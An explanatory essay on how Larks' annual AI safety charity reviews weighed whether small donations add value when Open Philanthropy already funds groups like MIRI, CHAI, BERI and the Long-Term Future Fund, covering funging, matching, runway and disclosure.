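# Larks on whether small donors add anything where Open Philanthropy already funds AI safety

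## What does it mean for a small donor to "funge" with a large funder?

From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous writer called Larks published a yearly review of research in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to choose charities and careers by how much good they do. Larks wrote for potential donors who had already chosen AI risk as their cause and had to decide between the organisations working on it. Larks compared the task to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's work on companies.

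Larks read the papers each organisation had produced over the year, judged what they contributed, and compared that with what the organisation had spent. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical work, spent about $1.75 million, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford about $1.4 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute about $170,000. AI safety has no unit of output comparable to the years of life that GiveWell can count, so the comparisons relied on Larks' judgement.

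Dividing an organisation's output by its budget gives its average output per dollar, but a $1,000 donation pays for whatever the organisation does with $1,000 more than it would otherwise have had. Larks used the average as a starting point, then looked for reasons why the next dollar might do more or less. In the reviews from 2018 onwards, Larks also compared reserves as a rough measure of urgency, dividing cash and promised grants by the part of next year's budget that no funder had yet committed to pay. Larks was wary of charities that asked for more when they already held enough to cover a year's spending.

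The effect of the next dollar also depends on what other donors give, and Open Philanthropy was a very large donor. It advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on how to give away most of their fortune, and their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for the grants. Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell, and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and awarded it another $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The second grant came to $1.25 million a year, when MIRI was spending about $1.9 million a year. Open Philanthropy was also one of the funders that together gave at least $5 million to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Larks wrote in 2017 that the field's most important funder was probably Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and also ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools smaller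 donors' money.

A funder of that size can react to what small donors do. Suppose a charity needs $2 million, and a large funder intends to pay whatever is missing at the end of the year. Without small donors, the funder pays $2 million. If a small donor gives $10,000, the funder pays $1,990,000. The donation leaves the charity's budget unchanged and gives the funder $10,000 more to spend elsewhere.

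Funging happens when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same charity and spend the money on something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) derives the word from "fungibility" and uses it for any spending that crowds out money from other sources. GiveWell uses "leverage" to mean influence over how others allocate their funds. Its *The fungibility question* (2024) illustrates funging and leverage with a wedding registry. Once a great-aunt has bought the toaster, the other guests spend their money on something else. But if guests have bought six of twelve place settings, the next guest may feel moved to complete the set.

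### Two problems that resemble funging

Funging can also happen within a single charity. When a donor restricts a gift to one project, the charity can move its own unrestricted money out of that project. GiveWell's *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009) gives the example of Smile Train, which funds doctors in poor countries to treat cleft lip and palate. GiveWell believed that Smile Train had more money for this work than suitable doctors could use. A gift restricted to the doctors would then free the same sum for research and educational materials, which the donor would in effect have paid for.

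A restriction changes a project's budget only to the extent that the gift exceeds the unrestricted money already in it. If a charity has put $100,000 of unrestricted money into a project, a restricted gift of $20,000 may add nothing, while one of $150,000 must add at least $50,000. GiveWell guessed that restrictions seldom have a real effect. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that charities are surely not so efficient at undoing their donors' wishes. He thought perhaps half of them would spend more on whatever donors earmarked, though he had no first-hand knowledge of such charities.

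Larks ran into this problem in 2016, when the Centre for Effective Altruism absorbed a small research group called the Global Priorities Project. The Centre had once divided its unrestricted donations in proportion to the restricted ones, so earmarking a gift had some effect, but it had dropped that policy. Larks could no longer see how a donor could ensure that the project benefited. The gift would still have raised the Centre's total income by its full amount, which does not happen when donors funge with each other.

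The other situation that can be mistaken for funging is when a charity has no good use for more money, whoever gives it. It may, for example, lack trained staff. In 2009, GiveWell advised donors to ask a charity what it would do with more funds than it currently expects. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* adds that a good record is not enough because, if returns diminish, the average result of past spending overstates what further spending will achieve. This problem can arise with only one donor, whereas funging requires a second donor who adjusts their giving in response to the first. The two can occur together. A large grant may pay for a charity's best projects and leave only weaker ones for the next dollar, even if the funder never changes the grant.

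### What a gift is worth

A short formula keeps these things apart. It is an illustration and does not come from Larks. Let *m* be the good that one more dollar does at the charity, and *a* the good that one more dollar does in the large funder's next best use, both by the small donor's own lights. Let *f* be the funging rate, the number of dollars the funder withdraws for each dollar the small donor gives. The charity ends up with 1 − *f* dollars more, and the funder has *f* dollars more to spend elsewhere. So the counterfactual value of the gift, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is, per dollar:

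**(1 − *f*)*m* + *fa***

A charity without room for more funding has a low *m*. A charity whose large funder gives much less when others donate has an *f* near 1. If the funder instead adds money because others gave, as in donation matching, *f* is negative.

| What the large funder does | *f* | Value if *m* = 3, *a* = 2 | Value if *m* = 1, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops up a fixed budget | 1 | 2 | 2 |
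| Gives a fixed sum | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Matches one for one | −1 | 4 | 0 |

In the first column of values, the donor rates the charity above the funder's next best use of the money. Funging then reduces the value of the donor's gift by a third, and matching increases it by a third. Matching doesn't double the value because the funder's dollar would have done 2 units of good elsewhere, which must be subtracted from the 6 units that two dollars do at the charity.

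With *m* = 1 the order reverses. The donor now thinks the funder's alternative is better than the charity, so funging helps by freeing the funder's money for that alternative. A match does harm by pulling money away from it, and in this example the harm cancels the value of the gift entirely.

Under full funging, then, a gift is still worth *a*, but the large funder chooses how the money is used. Because *m* drops out of the sum, whatever the donor has learned about the charity no longer affects the gift's value. If one funder topped up every organisation in Larks' reviews to a fixed budget, a reader could pick any of them with the same result, since each gift would pay for the funder's next grant, which might be outside AI safety or many years away.

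Whether this is bad news depends on how far the donor and the funder disagree. If *m* and *a* are equal, the gift is worth the same at every value of *f*. A funder can also believe that *a* is larger. In *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later (2016 update)*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered a "very tentative, unstable guess" that the last dollar it would ever give had a higher expected value than gifts to GiveWell's top charities did at the time. A small donor who shared that guess would have had no reason to mind being funged at those charities.

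Evaluators have to estimate *f* because nobody observes it. GiveWell does this for programmes that give children preventive malaria medicine. It puts the chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would step in at 65% in Togo and 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria. It estimates that the Global Fund's alternative spending is about 14% as valuable as spending on the malaria programme. With *m* = 1 and *a* = 0.14, the formula implies that a dollar keeps about 44% of its face value in Togo and 83% in Sokoto. This accounts for a good part of the gap between GiveWell's full estimates for the two places, which are about 11 and 30 times the value of giving cash. When a reader asked where the probabilities came from, the reply on GiveWell's blog was that they are "necessarily subjective guesses". An estimate for AI safety charities would be even less certain, because *m* and *a* are also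 matters of opinion there.

### Why each donor waits for the other

So far the small donor has moved first and the large funder has responded, but either may prefer to go second. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she does best to spend her money elsewhere, since the charity will get what it needs anyway. The same is true for Bob, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give. GiveWell preferred that they be honest with each other and pay half each.

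The dilemma arises only if Alice and Bob disagree about which charity is second best. Michelle Hutchinson made this point in a comment on the post, noting that if each trusted the other's judgement as much as their own, they would not mind who paid for the first charity and could look together for the next best one. Under the formula, Alice has no reason to wait if she thinks Bob's second choice is as good as hers.

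In 2014, GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give its top charities a bit more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could have waited until the end of the giving season and topped up each charity to its target, but GiveWell thought this would make individuals' choices between the charities meaningless, because everyone would in effect be supporting GiveWell's overall allocation. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the season began. GiveWell conceded that a gift might still lower the next year's grant, but called the link "very indirect and rough".

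A single large donor raised the problem again the same year. The donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have gone up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted fully on this information, it would have steered $1 million less to the charity, which would have ended with $6.3 million, a funging rate of 1. If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, the charity would have ended with $7.3 million, a rate of 0. They settled on $6.8 million. This was still $500,000 less than the charity would have received if the donor had kept quiet, but GiveWell feared that offsetting the full $1 million would encourage donors to hide their plans.

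A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) described three kinds of policy, which correspond closely to the rows of the table. Under "funging", Good Ventures would wait until about February and fill whatever gaps remained. The charities would get all they needed, but individuals would learn to stop giving. "Matching" would reward individuals for giving, but would let them decide how much Good Ventures gave and to whom. Under "splitting", Good Ventures would commit to a fair share of the gap and keep to it whatever others did. GiveWell chose splitting, with Good Ventures fully funding the most valuable needs and aiming to fund half of the rest. Open Philanthropy also did this with some AI safety groups.

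The fear behind this choice was that donors would eventually notice. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali, an economist, expected that funging might cause no trouble for a couple of years, but that people would in time realise that their donations did not matter. Participants in contribution experiments likewise take a while to respond when their incentives change. The notes also describe a compromise in which Good Ventures pays half of a charity's gap, waits for individuals to give, and then fills half of what is left. Each dollar from an individual then reduces the final top-up by 50 cents, so *f* is one half. In another version, Good Ventures guarantees that the charity reaches 80% of its target. A small gift is then fully funged as long as individuals together give less than 30% of the target, and not funged at all beyond that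 point, so its value depends on how much other people give.

Ben Hoffman questioned whether a large funder should guard itself in this way. His *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* considers the case in which Good Ventures thought the top charities worth funding in full and held back only to keep other donors from withdrawing. Hoffman found this framing needlessly adversarial, since the other donors had not begun to defect and he saw no reason for Good Ventures to start. Ali's remarks suggest a possible reason, since donors who respond slowly would look cooperative in the early years. But Ali was discussing experiments and theory, and neither GiveWell nor Hoffman had evidence of how GiveWell's donors would have behaved.

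## When Open Philanthropy pays half the budget, is a small gift matched or displaced?

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and it planned to pay about half of MIRI's budget. Larks wrote in the 2017 review that one might call this a one-for-one match on other people's donations, "but there are clearly game-theoretic problems here". Donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's process might also take the grant as a sign of MIRI's quality, but anyone who thought MIRI's returns diminished over the multi-million-dollar range might now expect less from the next dollar.

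Of the three points, only the match is about how Open Philanthropy responds to a gift. The other two affect the estimate of what a dollar does at MIRI; one raises it and the other lowers it.

The grant was weaker evidence of MIRI's quality than its size suggests. On its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy attributed the increase largely to one machine learning researcher's very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after considering all its technical advisers' views, though it now saw a much more robust case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. Larks had already counted logical induction in MIRI's favour in 2016 and did not credit it again, so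 someone who had followed Larks' advice that year learned mainly that a respected outsider agreed about one paper.

As for diminishing returns, MIRI (2017) told donors in its December fundraiser that the amount of money it could use would grow roughly in proportion to the number of researchers it hired, and that it did not expect to run out of important work for them. But it had spent only $1.9 million that year, less than the $2.1–2.5 million it had predicted in April, because staff turnover left it with fewer new people than it had budgeted for. So at least in 2017, MIRI was short of staff more than of money. It suggested that this might be a better year than usual for its long-time supporters to consider other projects, though it knew of none that it rated higher at the margin.

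### Half of what?

Whether a small gift brings in more money depends on how Open Philanthropy sets its half of the budget. If it gives as much as all other donors combined, each dollar those donors add brings in another from Open Philanthropy. If it pays half of a budget it settled on beforehand, their extra dollars don't change what it gives.

The terms in MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) allow for both matching and displacement. The $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, which implies a total of $2.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half. It was also open to paying more later if MIRI could usefully spend more than the estimate, if Open Philanthropy thought the extra spending valuable enough, and if outside support kept Open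 Philanthropy's share at or below half. A small donor can directly help meet only the last of these conditions, so a gift draws in more money only when Open Philanthropy would give more but for a lack of outside support.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead because it doubted the research. Those doubts would have remained even if small donors had doubled their gifts that year.

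Earlier in 2017, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser described another version of the rule in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*. Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, sometimes by limiting its grant to the total given by all other donors, which Muehlhauser called "matching".

Under that rule, a gift can be matched or displaced. For example, if a charity has a target of $2.5 million and other donors give $1 million, Open Philanthropy also gives $1 million, and the charity falls $500,000 short. Another $10,000 from a small donor then brings in $10,000 more from Open Philanthropy. If other donors give $1.5 million instead, Open Philanthropy fills the remaining $1 million, and another $10,000 from a small donor reduces its grant by $10,000. The funging rate changes from −1 to 1 once other donors have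 covered half the target.

Donors who understand this have reason to time their gifts. When outside support is low, they do better to give before Open Philanthropy decides, because the gift makes more room for matching. When outside support is high, they do better to wait until the grant is final, because an earlier gift would only shrink it. Muehlhauser worried about both, asking whether some donors should "front-run us" and others "wait us out". These are probably the game-theoretic problems that Larks had in mind but did not spell out.

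### What the MIRI grants did

The 2017 grant paid MIRI a fixed $1.25 million a year for three years. That was about 66% of what MIRI spent in 2017, 45% of the $2.8 million it planned to spend in 2018, and 36% of the $3.5 million it planned for 2019. Gifts made in those years could not change the amount, so the funging rate under the grant itself was close to zero. Neither Larks nor Open Philanthropy drew this inference, which is based on the grant's terms.

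MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser offers a rough test. Its highest target was $1.25 million, and it raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors, after a separate $1.01 million donation earlier in the year. Open Philanthropy could have doubled its yearly payment and still given no more than all the other donors combined. In 2018 it paid the scheduled $1.25 million, plus $150,000 for a separate programme to retrain people for AI safety work. MIRI already had ample outside support, so one more gift that winter could not have led Open Philanthropy to give more.

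MIRI could also receive up to $300,000 that winter through an explicit match, a "Matching Challenge". It had reached that limit by 27 December, so the challenge did not match later gifts.

Any match from Open Philanthropy therefore had to come through a later grant. In early 2019, before the three years were over, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $2,112,500 over two years, on top of the payments it had already promised. According to MIRI (2019), this raised Open Philanthropy's total support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. Larks reported that MIRI's planned 2019 budget was around $4.8 million, well above its earlier projection. Open Philanthropy made a further grant in 2020, and MIRI estimated Open Philanthropy's share of its predicted 2020–21 budgets at roughly 60%.

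| Year | MIRI's budget | Open Philanthropy's support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.9m (spent) | $1.25m | 66% |
| 2018 | $2.8m (planned) | $1.4m | 50% |
| 2019 | $4.8m (planned) | $2.31m | 48% |
| 2020–21, per year | about $7.3m (implied by the share) | $4.38m | 60% |

In the 2018 and 2019 rows, Open Philanthropy seems to keep its share of MIRI's budget near half as MIRI grows. If so, the donors who helped MIRI grow in 2018 also helped bring in a larger grant in 2019, so their gifts were matched after a delay.

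But Open Philanthropy said it set each amount by averaging the votes of a committee of staff and outside advisers, which it had created for its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives much the same view of MIRI's pros and cons as before and does not mention other donors' gifts. Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 amount in the same way. Committee members may well have considered what others were giving, but MIRI's hiring plans could have persuaded the committee and the small donors separately, so the figures cannot show how much the committee added for each dollar other donors gave.

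They do show that half was not a firm limit. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to that year's grant. If it paid all of this in 2019, its share of the planned budget was about 59%. The 60% in 2020–21 is harder to interpret, because $1.46 million of the new grant was originally to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had partnered with Open Philanthropy. Without his money, the share is about 50%. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership, and other funders supplied the $1.46 million.

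Earlier gifts can also shrink a later grant, because a charity with more money in the bank has a weaker case for a large renewal. GiveWell had conceded a loose link of this kind for its own top charities. Suppose, for illustration, that a donor sees a 30% chance that a later grant will fully match a gift and a 10% chance that it will fully offset it. The expected funging rate is then −0.2. With the earlier values of 3 for a dollar at the charity and 2 for the funder's next best use, the gift is worth 3.2 per dollar, compared with 3 if the funder doesn't respond and 4 if it is certain to match the gift. On guesses like these, the estimated value of the gift depends far more on the donor's opinion of MIRI than on the possible match.

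### Was it a bad policy?

After discussing whether Open Philanthropy's 50% limit worked as a match, Larks concluded in the 2018 review that the limit was a bad idea. Larks considered matching schemes for a particular charity "somewhat dishonest", but admitted to having funded at least one. Some charities argued that the limit gave outside donors a one-for-one match. Larks did not recall Open Philanthropy itself making this argument, although Muehlhauser had called the limit "matching" the year before, in a list of concerns about it.

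Larks thought it ironic that GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, had criticised matching in 2011. In *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*, GiveWell said it could easily have found donors to "match" gifts to its top charities, but those donors would have given the money anyway. It called this illusory matching and considered it dishonest to tell people that their gifts would be doubled. It distinguished this from coordination matching, where a funder pays part of a project's cost only if others cover the rest, and influence matching, where a funder tries to sway others by giving only if they do.

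The 2017 MIRI grant comes closest to coordination matching, because Open Philanthropy wanted MIRI to be able to raise the other half. The charge of dishonesty therefore applies mainly to charities that tell donors their gifts are doubled when the large grant is already settled. GiveWell noted that even a genuine coordination match doesn't add a dollar for every dollar given, since the funder pays only if the charity raises the whole amount. Open Philanthropy would find it harder to answer GiveWell's objection to influence matching, which is that donors who respond to a match may leave the charity they think best, and they teach large funders to attach conditions to money they would otherwise have given freely.

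In 2011, GiveWell did not rule out offering a donation match itself one day, as long as it was open about the kind of match. It began offering matches around 2020. According to *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), it planned to check that the matching donors would not otherwise have given.

Larks made an exception for matches that let donors choose any charity, as many employers' schemes do, and urged everyone to use them in full. *The counterfactual validity of donation matching* recommends a similar rule. A donor who rated Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants as highly as MIRI would have gained nothing even from a perfect match.

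Larks' main complaint, though, was that the limit is wasteful. At best, outside donors have to cover the rest, so the charity spends money on fundraising and the donors spend time on research. At worst, nobody does, and valuable projects go unfunded.

The MIRI grant page mentions the aim of paying about half but doesn't explain it. Muehlhauser's reason was that a charity's funding becomes "fragile" if it depends too much on one source. MIRI added that the limit helped funders to coordinate and organisations to stay independent. This is a reason to accept the costs Larks described, since a charity gets a second base of support only by looking for one. But a 50% limit still leaves a charity's funding quite fragile. If Open Philanthropy had left, MIRI would have lost $1.25 million of a $2.5 million budget. A large funder can also soften its departure without asking small donors for anything.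 In 2015, GiveWell described "exit grants" that wind down support gradually and give a charity time to adjust.

Larks had also wanted other donors involved because, as the 2017 review said, the field's vitality should not depend on a single person, meaning Nick Beckstead, who investigated the MIRI grant. When others have to supply half the money, the charity must convince someone besides Beckstead. Those donors form their own judgement by doing the research that Larks counted as a drawback. The benefit disappears if they give only because they take Open Philanthropy's grant as a sign of quality.

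The fear of driving other donors away comes from GiveWell's 2015 reasoning about its top charities. If Good Ventures had funded them fully, GiveWell would have stopped recommending them to individuals, who were likely to give them tens of millions of dollars that year. GiveWell chose 50% partly because a round number would not look like a reaction to what it expected individuals to give. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Ali called this kind of splitting defensible because a funder can do it without negotiating with every donor. Hoffman objected in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that Good Ventures was so much richer than other donors that its fair share was probably above 80%. GiveWell dropped the approach in 2016.

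This argument is weaker for AI safety charities with few other supporters. GiveWell itself wrote that other donors' incentives matter less when a project has no other natural funders. It also made an exception for its top charities' most valuable needs. A similar exception here would address Larks' worst case, if the funder can tell which needs are most valuable.

MIRI avoided the worst case in 2017 because its other donors gave far more than their half. A new group without hundreds of supporters might have had to cut its plans if Open Philanthropy had held to the same limit.

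## Where did Larks think individual donors could still add something?

Larks kept giving to MIRI after Open Philanthropy agreed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. In 2017 most of Larks' donations went to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several threats to humanity. A smaller sum went to AI Impacts, which researches when and how advanced AI might arrive.

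Larks announced these choices at the end of each review in rot13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

| Year | Where Larks gave or planned to give |
|---|---|
| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI, with less to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and GCRI |
| 2019 | Probably the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), among others |
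| 2020 | CHAI, the LTFF and probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) |
| 2021 | The LTFF, with BERI the probable second choice |

Larks stopped giving to MIRI in 2018, a month after it announced that it would keep most new research internal. Larks accepted that some findings might be too dangerous to publish, but did not want to fund people just because they said their work was good. Larks considered whether major donors could read the secret research and vouch for it, but small donors would then contribute money and no judgement of their own. Larks had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement.

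CHAI received a donation that year because Larks admired its research and thought it had more room for funding than Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy had just awarded the institute $13.4 million over three years, and Larks thought it was limited more by talent than by money. Larks also donated to GCRI because it had perhaps matched the output of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on a far smaller budget. AI Impacts received no donation because it already had enough money to try expanding in 2019.

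Larks also planned to pay individual researchers for useful work they had already done, without asking them to apply. Most funders pay in advance and bear the risk that the work produces nothing useful.

Larks reviewed the field for a fourth year in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks probably donated to the LTFF that year, since Larks wrote in 2020 of giving to it "again" and had not listed it as a recipient in 2018.

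By 2020 Larks thought that more and more of the best work was being done at places where extra donations would make little difference, such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the groups doing first-class technical research, CHAI seemed most likely to benefit from more money. A year later donors had even fewer options, because MIRI was not running a fundraiser, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were not looking for donations, and Oxford University had temporarily barred the Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising.

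### How long would the money last?

Larks measured urgency by dividing a charity's reserves by its budget. This gives the charity's runway, or how long its money would last at planned spending. By 2020 Larks was dividing by the next year's whole budget, not just the part without committed funding.

Larks generally discounted appeals from charities that wanted much more than about 18 months of runway. Money in the bank could pay for work now, at that charity or another, and future donors could pay for future work. Large reserves also free a charity from having to convince donors of its value, which Larks thought raised the risk of it "going rogue".

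In 2018 the threshold had been one year of reserves. A reader objected that a charity with one big fundraiser a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, while 18 months would give it time to recover from a bad one. Larks replied that a charity with 12 months of money in December could raise nothing all year and still be rescued the following December. But Larks conceded that this was "rather unfair", because it meant playing "donor-of-last-resort" with the other December donors. Larks would be waiting for others to give first, as in GiveWell's giver's dilemma.

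Larks also considered a charity that wants larger reserves than its donors think it needs. Suppose it has $1 million in the bank, spends $1 million a year and wants two years' reserves, while donors think one year's is enough. It halves its budget so that its money will last two years, and donors therefore give nothing. After a year it has $500,000 left and halves its budget again. Larks saw it as an advantage that such a charity would shrink towards nothing while donations went to groups that turn money into research faster.

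The test works poorly for some employers. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford told Larks that its runway meant little because it had to fund each post in full for several years. Larks treated that requirement as an extra cost of funding research there.

| Organisation | Cash and pledges, 2021 | Planned spending, 2022 | Runway, 2021 | Runway, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11m | $1.75m | 6.2 years | 1.8 years |
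| MIRI | $30m | $6m | 5.2 years | 2.1 years |
| GCRI | $0.6m | $0.35m | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| BERI | $2.4m | $2m | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| AI Impacts | $0.34m | $0.65m | 0.5 years | 0.95 years |

The runways are Larks' own figures. Dividing the dollar amounts gives slightly different runways because the amounts are rounded. Larks called the runway calculation "very naïve" and its results only suggestive.

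One weakness of using runway to judge urgency is that a charity looks more urgent if it plans to grow. AI Impacts spent $240,000 in 2021 and hoped to spend $650,000 in 2022. At its 2021 rate of spending, it had about 1.4 years of runway, nearly three times the figure in the table. A donor has to judge separately whether the expansion is worth paying for.

The test also cannot predict what a large funder will do next. When Larks chose CHAI in 2020, it had 1.8 years of runway. Open Philanthropy then gave it $12 million in 2021, more than CHAI's reserve at the end of that year. CHAI had planned to spend about $2.2 million in 2021 but spent only $1.25 million because of the pandemic, so a gift made in December 2020 probably paid for little extra research the next year. The gift may have slightly reduced Open Philanthropy's grant if Open Philanthropy took CHAI's reserves into account. Otherwise,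 it probably added to money that CHAI would spend years later.

MIRI's runway grew because it received several large cryptocurrency donations. A small donor who worried only about Open Philanthropy's funding would have missed the main change in MIRI's finances.

Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $68.5 million on AI in 2021, up from about $19 million in 2020. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, received $47 million of this, and CHAI received $12 million. Together they accounted for about 86% of the total, which left roughly $9.5 million for everyone else. Larks assumed that the Georgetown center needed no more donations. Open Philanthropy's total spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular small group was short of money.

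### BERI and the 100% guess

BERI helps university research groups with things their universities make difficult, such as hiring engineers and assistants. In 2020 Larks thought BERI could strengthen academic research while keeping a focus on AI risk, which direct grants to universities might lose. Larks' main reservation was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation" and that Larks hardly knew its director, Sawyer Bernath.

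Donors could restrict a gift to BERI's work with a particular group, such as CHAI. In 2021 Larks guessed that funging "might be ~100% for small donors". That guess is about how BERI would move its own money around, not about Open Philanthropy.

As with Smile Train, the restriction could fail while the gift still added to BERI's total budget.

A donor who trusts BERI's choices loses little by this. Larks noted that BERI rarely refused requests from the groups it supported and used its judgement mainly in choosing those groups. A donor who disliked most of them therefore could not solve the problem by earmarking a gift for the one they liked.

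BERI did have large funders. In a comment on the 2021 review, Bernath said that BERI received a lot of money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker whose largest funder is the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The LTFF also gave BERI $250,000 that year. If either funder based its grants on how much BERI still needed, a small gift could reduce those grants. Larks' low runway figure shows that BERI could use more money, but not who would otherwise have provided it.

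### The case for the Long-Term Future Fund

Larks was slow to come round to the LTFF. In 2017, when Nick Beckstead still ran the fund, Larks noticed that it seemed to be making hardly any grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism brought in new managers in 2018, but Larks doubted that this would solve the underlying problem. Larks thought that if the fund was really meant to support projects that Open Philanthropy would not, it should already have paid for some of the many it must have come across.

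A reader replied that, as far as they knew, the new managers had no other large pot of money that was easier to use. Larks called this a good point. Beckstead could recommend a promising project for a grant through his job at Open Philanthropy, whether or not small donors had given to the LTFF. Managers without that option needed the LTFF's donors, so a gift to the fund was more likely to pay for work that would otherwise go unfunded.

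By 2020 Larks valued the fund mainly because it could support small projects and individual researchers. A donor with $1,000 can read a large charity's papers and accounts, but would struggle to find a promising researcher who needs a year's income, let alone provide it. Larks knew of no other practical way for small donors to fund such work.

Larks calculated that the LTFF granted about $4.96 million in 2021, and estimated that 66% of this went to AI-related work and 85% to grants Larks would also have made. Larks was most enthusiastic about individual research, events and online platforms, and generally sceptical of paying people to improve their skills. The fund also showed Larks the applications it had narrowly rejected in its May round, and Larks would have been happy to fund some of them.

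Those rejections are better evidence about the value of an extra donation than the fund's average record, because they show what the managers might have funded with more money, at least in May. Larks saw no comparable list for most of the charities in the reviews and had to infer the value of extra money from the charities' past research and plans.

Larks also wanted the LTFF to be "sufficiently over-funded" that skilled people could confidently build a career on its grants. A researcher thinking of leaving a job needs to know that money will be available next year as well as this year. Reserves that would have counted against an ordinary charity could therefore be useful at the LTFF even before it spent them. This works only if researchers know about the reserves and trust the managers to keep funding good work.

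Larks found further support by asking organisations which group, other than themselves, they would most like to see funded. The LTFF was the clear winner in 2021, with general advice to fund something that seemed underfunded a distant second.

Larks did not publish the number of votes and acknowledged that the method favoured well-known, socially central organisations. Some of those asked might have hoped for grants from the LTFF, though Larks thought this mattered little because each could expect only a small share of any extra money. They may also have liked the fund because they knew its managers. Organisations with closer ties to Larks were more likely to answer.

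The LTFF also had a large funder, SFF, which gave it $2.1 million in 2021, equal to about two-fifths of what the LTFF paid out that year. If SFF gave less when small donors gave more, a donation to the LTFF would partly free Tallinn's money for SFF's other grants. Larks estimated that 75% of SFF's money went to things Larks would have funded, so a donor with Larks' views would have lost only part of the value of any displaced money.

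### A tax on donors?

Larks' main complaint in 2020 was that the LTFF gave too much to organisations that could raise money themselves. The managers had said they would keep focusing on individuals and small projects, but over a third of the roughly $1.5 million they granted that year went to major organisations, a larger share than in 2019. MIRI and the careers charity 80,000 Hours each received $100,000.

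Individual donors could assess these large organisations without help, so Larks called the LTFF's grants to them a mild "tax" on people who gave to the fund to reach smaller projects. For example, suppose a donor thinks a dollar does 3 units of good at a small project and 2 at a large organisation. If the fund sends a third of its money to large organisations, a dollar given to the fund does about 2.67 units of good. That is 11% less than if the fund supported only small projects, but still more than if the donor gave directly to a large organisation.

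An LTFF grant to MIRI also raised the same questions about Open Philanthropy's response as a direct donation.

One reader thought the complaint reasonable and noted that the managers seemed to see small projects as their comparative advantage. But this reader would not feel taxed if the managers judged that an established organisation could use the money best, as long as a meaningful share still went to projects the reader would never have heard of. The disagreement is about what donors want from the fund. Any grant to MIRI is a loss for donors who want access to obscure projects, but not for those who want the managers' judgement, unless the managers choose badly.

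In 2021 Larks had a more serious complaint, about disclosure. The latest grant round on the LTFF's website was from April, though there had been two since. The site's running total of payments was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth roughly $3.5 million. The site also did not mention the fund's several temporary managers. The LTFF had begun to let people apply anonymously, which Larks thought would make it harder for donors to check on the fund.

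Larks still gave to the LTFF because its managers had privately shared adequate information. Other small donors hadn't seen that information, so they could follow Larks' example but couldn't check the grants behind Larks' opinion. In 2018, Larks had refused to rely on trust when deciding whether to fund MIRI's secret research, but readers of the 2021 review had to rely partly on their trust in Larks when judging the LTFF.

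### Who could still check the funders?

Larks, crediting a forum user called Linch, wrote in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's dominance could make independent evaluation difficult, because nearly everyone able to judge its grants had received its money or might want it. A small donor with no such ties could therefore contribute an independent opinion, even if the donation itself displaced other money.

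But Larks was no longer well placed to do this either. In the 2021 review, Larks warned readers to assume that Larks might have a conflict of interest with any organisation it covered, and said that another ethical constraint prevented disclosing all of them. A reader suggested marking each conflict as mild or strong. Larks had tried something similar in a draft, but could not even reveal whether a conflict with a particular group existed. Larks therefore insisted that the final choice of the LTFF was not a recommendation.

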